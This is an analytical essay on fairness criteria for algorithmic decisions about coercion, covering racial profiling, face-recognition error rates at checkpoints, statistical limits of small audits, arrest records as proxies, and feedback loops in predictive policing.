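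Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect, because it removes an inequality, but can still be wrong overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate. A more promising reply is that equality concerns how a state treats people as well as how they end up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Cameron supported confining only the elderly, on the grounds that confining everyone would be levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends the egalitarian side. The elderly might reasonably object to bearing alone a burden that benefits everyone, and a group that police search more often for public safety might object for the same reason.

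Spreading a burden more widely may also reduce it. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1949 that officials who can pick out a few people for harsh treatment avoid the political backlash they would face if they treated everyone that way. Lord Bingham relied on this argument in the British detention case. Spreading the burden is risky, though, because the wider power may survive, as control orders did until 2011.

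The levelling-down objection is strong against accepting parity however it comes about, but it doesn't apply to a demand that the higher rate be brought down. For the face-matching software, that means fewer false matches for Black faces. Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to do this by setting a minimum standard that the program must meet for every group.

### What the person has done

Many philosophers would say the 9% threshold is wrong because people have a right not to be attacked, which they can lose through their own conduct. Someone who has lost it is "liable" to force. A statistic about similar people cannot make anyone liable, however accurate it is.

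In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (2020) compares two cases of mistaken self-defense. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia at night, stops when she stops, and then rushes at her in an alley. She tasers him, though he only meant to scare her. In the second, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin. She tasers him as he comes to shake hands, but the source was wrong. Most people think that Dahlia did not wrong Alex but that the dignitary, though blameless, did wrong Alishan. Yet the dignitary's evidence may have been better than Dahlia's, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference.

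A classifier's flag is more like the tip about Alishan. It may be very reliable, but the person flagged may have done nothing threatening and have no idea what caused the flag.

Bolinger explains the difference through the fair distribution of risk. Real and apparent threats can look the same, so even careful people will make mistakes. If everyone relied on their own judgment, the people quickest to use force would be safest, and the mistakes would fall mostly on groups already seen as suspicious. Those groups have a legitimate complaint, and a society can answer it only with a shared rule about which mistakes are acceptable. Defenders must be able to tell when the rule applies, and everyone else must be able to predict what will make them look dangerous. A rule that permits force whenever the evidence makes a threat likely fails the second requirement, because Alishan had no way to avoid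 the attack. Bolinger instead proposes a rule based on recognised signals of aggression, which people can choose not to give.

*Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (Bolinger 2017) opens with a real case of such a signal. A robber pointed a gun at a shop clerk, who shot one of the two robbers dead, and police later found that the gun was a toy. The 2020 article has an invented case at the other extreme. A woman is withdrawing cash in a motel lobby, in an area where she knows that Black men commit most armed robberies. A Black man runs in out of the rain and reaches into his coat for his wallet. She mistakes it for a gun and tasers him. If her statistics count as evidence, force is easier to justify against him than against a white man doing the same thing. Bolinger (2017) concludes that the extent of racial bias in the United States makes a simple evidence-based rule unjust, and that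 if no modified version works, the only just alternative is a rule that permits no mistakes.

The usual reply is that all evidence is statistical. Pointing a gun counts as a threat because people who do it are usually dangerous, and we trust an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are often right. This reply doesn't defeat Bolinger's account, which depends on whether people can control the signals they give, not on a special kind of evidence. But the account was designed for defensive violence, and extending it to every coercive state function would rule out practices that seem acceptable. Airports scan every passenger without suspecting any of them, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. The more serious the force, the more important it seems that the person's own conduct justifies it. But even for killing, the law of armed conflict doesn't always require this, since it lets armies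 attack enemy soldiers for being soldiers, whatever each of them has done.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. If so, c(FP), the weight given to a false positive, rises as confidence in the target falls. Low confidence then counts against a strike twice, because the target is more likely to be a civilian and because killing that civilian would be a graver wrong. On this view, a commander who kills a civilian after being 60% confident that the person was a combatant has done something worse than one who makes the same mistake at 95%.

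This still doesn't settle what threshold a commander should use. Lazar, quoted by Long, says that philosophers who believe in strict duties need to explain how to deal "with duty under doubt". Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe such duties as constraints on which actions are available. An army could, for example, prohibit any strike below 95% confidence and weigh harms and benefits only above that threshold, but someone would still have to justify choosing 95%.

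### Profiling by race and sex

Racial profiling raises the problem with lower stakes. Suppose 4% of one group and 2% of another carry illegal weapons, and police can search 1,000 people.

| | Weapons found | Innocent people searched, group with 4% | Innocent people searched, group with 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 500 from each group | 30 | 480 | 490 |
| Search only the group with 4% | 40 | 960 | 0 |

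Profiling finds ten more weapons and reduces the number of innocent people searched from 970 to 960, but all 960 now belong to one group. The probabilities behind the searches could be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test would not reveal any problem.

*Racial Profiling* (2004), by Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser, argues that a limited form of profiling may be justified if race really correlates with certain crimes and profiling helps to reduce them. It does not defend police harassment or the heavy use of race in actual American policing. Risse and Zeckhauser argue that being stopped because of one's race hurts mainly because of racism in the rest of society, and that most of this harm would remain if profiling ended. They do not treat a benefit to everyone as a reason to burden one group. According to Long, they hold that effects on other people can justify treating a group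 differently only if those people belong to the same group.

Annabelle Lever replied in 2005, in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify*, that Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser underestimate the harm of profiling. She argues that they attribute the worst of it to background racism, as if profiling did not contribute. Background racism also makes even a minor burden harder to bear and harder to justify. A ten-minute search is harder to bear for someone whom police stop every month than for someone they have never stopped. In a 2018 article, Adam Hosein objects that racial profiling gives the people it targets good reason to feel that they have an inferior political status.

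Lever's reply seems to be the stronger argument. We normally have reason to give a burden more weight when it falls on people whom society already treats badly. But the reply does not show that using group membership is always wrong. In the Broward County data that Corbett-Davies and Goel analyse, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A court that ignores sex will therefore detain some women while releasing men who pose a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

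Few people think this degrades men, although it makes them look riskier by comparison. Lever and Hosein suggest that the main wrong in racial profiling is the damage to a group's standing, which would explain the different reactions. The reactions are harder to explain if the wrong is judging individuals by statistics, because the Wisconsin tools do that to everyone. Error rates measure how many innocent people in each group the police search, but not what the searches mean to those people, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

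### Foreigners and enemy civilians

Hosein's argument is about the standing of citizens, and Jackson's works only if the people affected can vote. Neither clearly covers a traveller at a border or a family in a war zone. If members of a society owe equal treatment only to one another, fairness criteria might not apply in border control or war.

Utilitarians count everyone's interests equally, so they give harm to a foreigner the same weight as harm to a citizen. Card and Smith note that most writers on consequentialism demand this impartiality, while critics object that it ignores relationships and care. Most people think a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners. Whether it may also take less care to avoid harming foreigners by mistake is a separate question.

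The philosopher Michael Blake has argued that a state wrongs its own citizens when it selects immigrants by race, because refusing people of a certain race signals to citizens of that race that they are less welcome than others. This argument doesn't assume that foreigners have any right to equal treatment, but it applies less well to a country with no citizens of the excluded race. Sarah Fine, in *Immigration and Discrimination* (2016), argues that Blake's account focuses on the wrong people, because a racist policy directly wrongs those it turns away, who are its most obvious victims.

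Fine's view is more convincing when the issue is force. Someone who accepts that a state may choose its immigrants can still think that officers need a reason they could give a traveller for searching or detaining them. The case is clearer still when face-matching software confuses a traveller with someone on a watchlist. The traveller can object that the officers have the wrong person without claiming any right to enter, and has the same grounds for objecting as a citizen. If the software makes this mistake a hundred times as often with travellers of one race as with others, those travellers can also ask for an explanation of the disparity.

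In war, the people who benefit from a decision and the people harmed by its mistakes are usually on opposite sides. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a single detention threshold can be best for each community separately, provided that each community bears most of the harms and gets most of the benefits. This condition roughly holds for violent crime, since most victims know their attackers. It fails for an airstrike, which makes the attacking side's soldiers safer if it kills a fighter but kills civilians on the other side if it was a mistake.

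Group error rates can therefore miss the largest inequality. Civilian men and women in a war zone could both have a false positive rate of 20% while the attacking country's civilians face no risk. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO ordered its pilots to fly out of range of Serbian anti-aircraft missiles. No NATO personnel died in combat, but the bombing killed several hundred civilians. Some just war theorists treat such choices as a problem of distribution, in which commanders have to divide risk between their own soldiers and civilians on the other side, and may have to give up some chance of success to protect either.

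A classification threshold makes the same division. The commander who counts killing a civilian as 19 times as bad as missing a fighter has a threshold of 95%. If the commander decides that enemy civilians count for half as much, the ratio falls to 9.5 and the threshold to about 90%. That drop of about five percentage points nearly doubles the chance that a strike at the threshold kills a civilian, from 5% to about 9.5%.

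Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin defended a priority of this kind in 2005, arguing that a state fighting terrorism has a stronger duty to protect its own soldiers than to protect civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. They said that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers carry weapons and pose a threat, so they must accept some extra risk to spare civilians of any nationality. They proposed that an army should fight among enemy civilians as carefully as it would among its own. Under that test, a commander who would want 95% confidence before firing into a street at home should require the same confidence abroad.

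## What happens to the criteria when the people sought are rare?

Police rearrested about half of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data and two-fifths of the white ones. The people sought by a camera at a station or border crossing may make up one in several thousand of those who pass it. The definitions of the criteria don't change at such low base rates, but a check that worked tolerably for COMPAS can give absurd results.

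### Two groups at a checkpoint

Suppose 100,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, pass through a checkpoint, and 10 people in A and 40 in B are wanted. In each group, face-matching software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people | 10 | 40 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 36 |
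| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/109 = 8% | 36/136 = 26% |

An officer who responds to every alert will stop the wrong person eleven times out of twelve in group A and about three times out of four in group B. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, explains such results with the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If p is the base rate, then

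**odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × p/(1 − p)**

The checkpoint software has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001 = 900 in both groups. The odds that an alert is right are therefore about 0.09 in A (9 correct alerts for every 100 false ones) and 0.36 in B. The odds are four times as high in B because its base rate is four times as high, even though the base rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points.

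For alerts in A to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. Courts face a milder version of this problem. Pollanen reports that in most American jurisdictions police arrest 2–5% of defendants for a violent felony while they await trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and published evidence suggests that current tools achieve 2 to 6. By the formula, between 6% and 16% of their flags would be right, so a court would have to detain roughly 6 to 17 people to prevent one violent offence. Rescaling the scores, a common remedy for miscalibration, doesn't help if it leaves everyone in the same order, because the tool gets no better at distinguishing people who will offend from those who won't.

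Calibration is still possible at the checkpoint if officers take an alert to mean an 8% chance that a person from group A is wanted and a 26% chance for a person from group B. But suppose they think that missing a wanted person is nine times as bad as a needless stop. They should then stop people only when that chance is at least 10%, which means acting on alerts in group B and ignoring those in group A. All 100 innocent people they stop would come from group B, even though the software has equal error rates for both groups.

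An agency might instead want alerts to be equally reliable in both groups. If the detection rate stays at 90%, the agency can achieve this in two ways.

| | False alerts in A | False alerts in B | Positive predictive value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce false alerts in A | 25 | 100 | 26% |
| Increase false alerts in B | 100 | 400 | 8% |

Increasing false alerts in B would be levelling down, since it would flag 300 more innocent people. Reducing them in A would spare 75 people, but an agency that could do this for A would presumably want to do it for B too, and if it succeeded, the difference in reliability would return. Either way, making alerts equally reliable leaves innocent members of B four times as likely to be flagged as innocent members of A, which is a serious drawback.

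### Parity, accuracy and ratios

The software flags 0.109% of group A and 0.136% of group B. When almost every flag is false, the share of a group that the software flags is close to its false positive rate, so statistical parity mostly compares false alerts. The auditing toolkit by Saleiro and colleagues lets users apply an "80% rule", under which the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. The checkpoint just passes, because 109/136 is 0.80. If engineers eliminated every false alert, the software would no longer flag 200 innocent people. It would flag 9 people in A and 36 in B, so the ratio would fall to 0.25 and the checkpoint would fail the test.

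Overall accuracy is even less useful. The software makes 101 mistakes in A and 104 in B, so it is 99.9% accurate for both. Switching it off would leave only the wanted people misclassified, 10 in A and 40 in B, and accuracy would rise to 99.99% in A and 99.96% in B.

Ratios between error rates can exaggerate a difference or hide one. In these invented cases, 100,000 innocent people from each group pass a camera.

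| False positive rates | Ratio | Extra people wrongly flagged in the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million and 10 in a million | 10 | 0.9 on average |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | 1.2 | 20 |

The ratio also depends on whether an auditor compares the people wrongly flagged or those correctly left alone. With error rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, one group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but the shares correctly left alone, 99.9% and 99.6%, are almost identical. If one group has no errors, the auditor can't calculate a ratio. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects, and one current recommendation, according to *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, is to report only the absolute difference.

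Absolute counts are more useful for measuring how many people bear the mistakes. If police move the cameras so that 300,000 people from group B pass them instead of 100,000, B will have about 300 false alerts while A still has 100, even though no error rate has changed. To tell whether the software treats the groups differently, an auditor also needs the number of people scanned in each, because a larger group will have more false alerts even if the software treats both the same.

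A partial compromise is to cap the false positive rate for every group. The *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* uses a cap of 1 in 1,000, taken from police guidance, to help judge whether a difference between groups matters. On its own, that cap would allow 99 false alerts in one group of 100,000 people and none in another of the same size.

### Searching a long list

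The checkpoint's 0.1% is the result of many separate comparisons. Software compares each traveller's face with every face on the list, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If f is the chance that it wrongly matches two different people, and the list contains N people, the chance of at least one false match is

**1 − (1 − f)^N**

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, start from this formula. Suppose f is one in a million.

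| People on the list | Chance of a false match | False alerts per 100,000 innocent travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 995 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,516 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63,212 |

The checkpoint corresponds to the first row. If police listed another 9,000 people who never travel that way, alerts would be right less than 1% of the time in A and about 3.5% of the time in B. As long as the chance of a false match is small, it grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, uses this to estimate one British system's false alert rate at 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 faces listed and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000.

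The make-up of the list matters too, because software more easily confuses people of the same sex or ethnicity. Suppose the chance of falsely matching two people's photographs is one in a million for two men or two women, and one in ten million for a man and a woman. If the list has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, every innocent traveller has a 0.55% chance of a false match. If it has 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the chance is 0.91% for a man and 0.19% for a woman. Software that is equally accurate for both sexes when comparing two photographs can therefore falsely flag men almost five times as often as women.

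The composition of a list can even reverse a disparity. Drozdowski and colleagues tested an open-source system on photographs of about 13,000 people. When it compared pairs of photographs, false matches were almost four times as likely between women as between men. With a list that was 75% male, men and women had nearly the same chance of a false match, and with one that was 90% male, men had a higher chance than women. An agency could therefore equalise the rates by adding men to the list, without lowering any woman's chance of a false match.

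Long lists also make mistakes harder to catch. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that as a list grows, the best wrong match looks more like the face being checked, while scores for true matches hardly change. An officer who checks a false match by eye is therefore comparing the traveller with the closest lookalike among thousands of people. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) also found that blurred or low-resolution images can greatly increase false positives.

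### Moving the threshold

Face-matching software can have unequal error rates even if it applies the same similarity threshold to everyone. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), photos of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than photos of two different men in all three ethnic groups studied, so more of the women's pairs were falsely matched at any given threshold.

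Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each group. The curves have the same spread, but B's average is half a standard deviation higher. The table gives thresholds in standard deviations above A's average.

| Threshold | False matches per million comparisons in A | In B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 | 4,860 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 233 | 201 | 7.3 |
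| 5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 12 |

Raising the threshold almost eliminates the difference in the number of mistakes between the groups but increases the ratio. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would call the strictest setting the least fair, although it is the best of the three for innocent people in B. Similarly, in the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 40 to 45 halved the gap between Black and white people but increased the ratio from about 23 to 29, though the rates for white people are based on very few false alerts.

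An agency could also set a higher threshold for B alone. In the example, raising it by half a standard deviation would equalise the false match rates. Long objects that separate thresholds treat people at the same risk differently. This objection is weaker here because a similarity score is not a probability, and the same score is weaker evidence of a match in B than in A.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found this problem on real faces. Converting scores into strength of evidence the same way for everyone overstated the evidence for Indian and Black faces and understated it for white faces. Separate thresholds could correct such errors, but the software would first have to sort people by race or sex, and anyone it sorted wrongly would get the wrong threshold. Even with equal false match rates, alerts would still be less reliable in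 the group with fewer wanted people, as at the checkpoint.

### Too few mistakes to compare

The checkpoint example assumes that the error rates are known. A real agency has to estimate them, and a good system produces very few errors to count.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 innocent people from each group and get no false alerts. If a group's true false positive rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. For n people, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. With 1,000 people, the limit is about 0.3%, so the result is consistent with zero to about 300 false alerts among each group's 100,000 travellers.

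The rule applies separately to each group. A test of 3,000 people that includes only 100 from a minority cannot rule out a false positive rate of 3% for that minority. Evaluators cannot compensate for the small sample by having the same people walk past the camera repeatedly, because someone who resembles a person on the list may cause a false alert every time. In the Corsight test, all seven false alerts at one setting came from three people.

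A few errors are only slightly more informative than none. Suppose a camera scans equal numbers of people from groups A and B and produces ten false alerts, two in A and eight in B. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for B's share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%, so B's false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 times to almost 39 times A's.

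If only a quarter of the people scanned were from B, the same ten alerts would be much stronger evidence of unequal false positive rates. If the rates were equal, eight or more of the ten would come from B only about once in 2,400 trials. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in a year involved Black people, an imbalance the force called not statistically significant. Nobody can check that conclusion without knowing what share of the people scanned were Black.

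Small samples can also create the appearance of bias. If two groups have the same true rate and each should have two false alerts on average, their counts will differ by chance about 79% of the time. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity exaggerate differences between groups because of this chance variation, especially when some groups are small.

The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that is not statistically significant as proof of fairness. Mansfield's criteria count a system as equitable when the difference is not significant, so a test with fewer participants is easier to pass. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, objected that the force's public claims relied on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported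 by facts*.

Detection rates are also hard to compare because so few wanted people pass the camera. Finding nine out of ten, as in group A, is compatible with a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Suppose one group's false positive rate is double the other's, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard calculation, they need about 23,500 innocent people from each group if the lower rate is 0.1%, and about 1.4 million from each if it is 1 in 60,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial at London rail stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. That is too few false matches to reveal even a large difference between groups.

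Evaluators can produce more errors by using a much longer list or a lower threshold than police would. Mansfield used a list of about 178,000 faces and scaled the results down. Scaling for length is fairly safe if the make-up of the list stays the same or the evaluator adjusts for it. Results from a lower threshold are harder to apply to police use, because both the difference and the ratio between groups' error rates change with the threshold. Estimating them at the stricter threshold requires assuming a shape for the score distributions in a range with hardly any errors to test that assumption.

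## Can error rates be known when the state's own actions produce the records?

Error rates and calibration both compare predictions with true outcomes. Evaluators of face-matching software can recognise a mistake, though they may have too few to count, but in much of policing nobody can tell whether a prediction was wrong. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues use the example of screening for diabetes, where a blood test shows who has the disease. Police have no such test for who has committed a burglary. They have records of reports, searches and arrests, which depend partly on where officers went and whom they suspected.

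### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

ProPublica wanted to know which defendants had reoffended, but it could only check who faced a new charge. Such a substitute is called a proxy, and it can distort every measure in the two-by-two table. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, 300 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in A and 30% of those in B, and they never arrest an innocent person. A perfect program flags exactly the 300 reoffenders in each group. An auditor who treats arrest as the true outcome would get these results.

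| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and arrested | 180 | 90 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 120 | 210 |
| Measured false positive rate | 120/820 = 15% | 210/910 = 23% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 0% |

The audit would show a bias against group B, although the program makes no mistakes and police treat B more leniently. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would have no measured errors in the audit, but it would miss 40% of the reoffenders in A and 70% of those in B.

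Calibration has the same weakness. A score of 18% for everyone in A and 9% for everyone in B would match the arrest records, even though both groups reoffend at a rate of 30%. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute are also rates of rearrest. Nobody can tell from those records alone how much of the gap between Black and white defendants comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in policing.

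### The people nobody searched

Some outcomes can be observed directly, without a proxy, but only in some cases. Police learn whether a driver has drugs in the car only if they search it. If they search every flagged car and no others, they have outcomes for all the flagged cars and none for the rest. Similarly, courts can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a detained one would have.

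*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyses 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Officers searched 3.1% of the white drivers they stopped and found contraband in 32% of those searches. They searched 5.4% of Black drivers and found contraband in 29%. The error rates below are based on these figures and a guess about how many of the drivers not searched had contraband.

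| Assumed share of unsearched drivers with contraband | False negative rate, white drivers | False positive rate, white drivers | False positive rate, Black drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

The false negative rate could be almost anything, depending on how many of the unsearched drivers were innocent. The false positive rate hardly depends on that guess, because searches are so rare that most innocent drivers must be among those not searched. Even if the guess differs for the two groups, officers searched innocent Black drivers at about 1.7 to 2 times the rate for innocent white drivers. So some error rates can be estimated even when officers learn only about the people they search. This method fails when an agency acts against a large share of people, as a court does if it detains half of its defendants, and it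 doesn't cover drivers whom police never stopped.

Police could get the missing data by searching a random sample of drivers. If about 1% carried contraband, police would need roughly 9,500 searches to estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points, and some 9,400 of the people searched would be innocent.

### Patrols that add to their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and officers then patrol those places. If they record more crime because they are there, the next forecast will send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn, an imaginary container of coloured balls.

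1. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides where their only officer goes.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour. The area without a patrol cannot gain a ball.

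If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. The police could patrol for ever without learning that the crime rates are the same.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each area's share of crime, so B should get 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%. If b is B's current share of patrols, then

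**chance that the next recorded crime is in B = 0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))**

| B's share of patrols | Chance that the next recorded crime is in B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The chance is always higher than B's current share, so B's share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100%, even though B has only slightly more crime than A.

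Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If their reports are accurate and count as much as the crimes officers discover, B receives 53.6% of patrols in the long run in the same model. That is close to the correct 52.4%, so the runaway result depends heavily on police relying on crimes they discover themselves. The problem may be worse in real software. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a widely sold American forecasting product, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

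The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, both areas then add to the records at the same pace. This worked in the simulations, but it assumes that residents' reports and officers' discoveries both track true crime rates.

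In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those areas were non-white and poor. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. When they simulated officers recording 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on those places.

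The 20% was an assumption, and PredPol says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because a survey offered an independent check, and that any unrepresentative records would cause the same problem. Her reply is good on the starting data but weaker on feedback, because patrols can also prevent crime.

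Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the effects of patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the 500-foot squares that officers had to patrol. The software kept calculating the old squares but sent them to no one, so Jabri could compare places with similar predicted risk but different levels of patrol. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. The evidence that they increased recorded traffic offences was weaker.

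Patrols can raise recorded crime by uncovering traffic offences or lower it by deterring robbery, so feedback can run in either direction. Deterrence also makes the error rates unreliable. If the software correctly forecasts a robbery and a patrol prevents it, the forecast will appear in the records as a false positive.

Choosing which crimes to forecast can reduce the problem. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, forecast only serious violence such as homicide and robbery, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are present.

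### Crimes that victims do not report

Victims and witnesses supply around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Software that relies on victims' reports should be less prone to feedback, but victims don't report every crime. They reported 63% of robberies and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to American survey figures cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021).

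Akpinar and colleagues simulated the consequences in Bogotá, using a survey that asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and, if so, whether they had told the police. They generated six years of artificial crime data to match the answers, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells where it predicted the most crime.

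| District | Residents who were victims in half a year | Victims who told the police | Hot spots the model picked, compared with the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city but got about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. These errors arise without any feedback from patrols, and they leave some people without protection while exposing others to too much policing.

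Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots. The hot spots were often in the wrong cells, though, because the rate for a whole district doesn't show where within it the unreported crimes happened. A reliable correction would need a separate survey in each of several hundred small areas. Police also can't guess the rates from who lives there. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims were most likely to report an assault when victim and offender were both Black.

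Officers may also resist a correction. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two invented neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports and look up the reporting rates. They were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% when they had to adjust for reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve their average results, because the captains who most needed its advice overrode it.

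### Judging searches by what they find

Researchers who lack the full table often use only the part that police can observe. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker first proposed for lending, compares how often decisions succeed across groups. For searches, this "hit rate" is the positive predictive value. If officers find contraband less often when they search Black drivers than when they search other drivers, they are presumably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

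The flaw in this reasoning is called infra-marginality. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race.

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a search | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of contraband among drivers searched | 75% | 50% |
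| Hit rate | 75% | 50% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, even though everyone faces the same threshold. A hit rate averages over everyone officers search, including people far above the threshold, while discrimination in this sense concerns the people just above it. Hedden's coin rooms had unequal positive predictive values for the same reason.

The economists Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the test in 2001 with a model in which drivers respond to the risk of a search. If one kind of driver carried contraband more often, officers would search that kind more and those drivers would carry less, until every kind was equally worth searching. No driver's chance of carrying contraband would then be far above the search threshold, and the hit rate would equal the threshold. As Simoiu and colleagues note, critics object that the model requires drivers to know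 exactly how likely a search is.

Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds with their threshold test. They assume that an officer judges each driver's chance of having contraband and searches if that chance exceeds a threshold for the driver's race. They then find the thresholds and distributions of risk that best fit the search rates and hit rates of all 100 departments.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
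|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Under the formula Long uses to weigh the two errors, a 15% threshold treats missing contraband as about six times as bad as a needless search, and a 7% threshold treats it as about 13 times as bad. On these estimates, officers cared much less about searching an innocent driver if the driver was Black.

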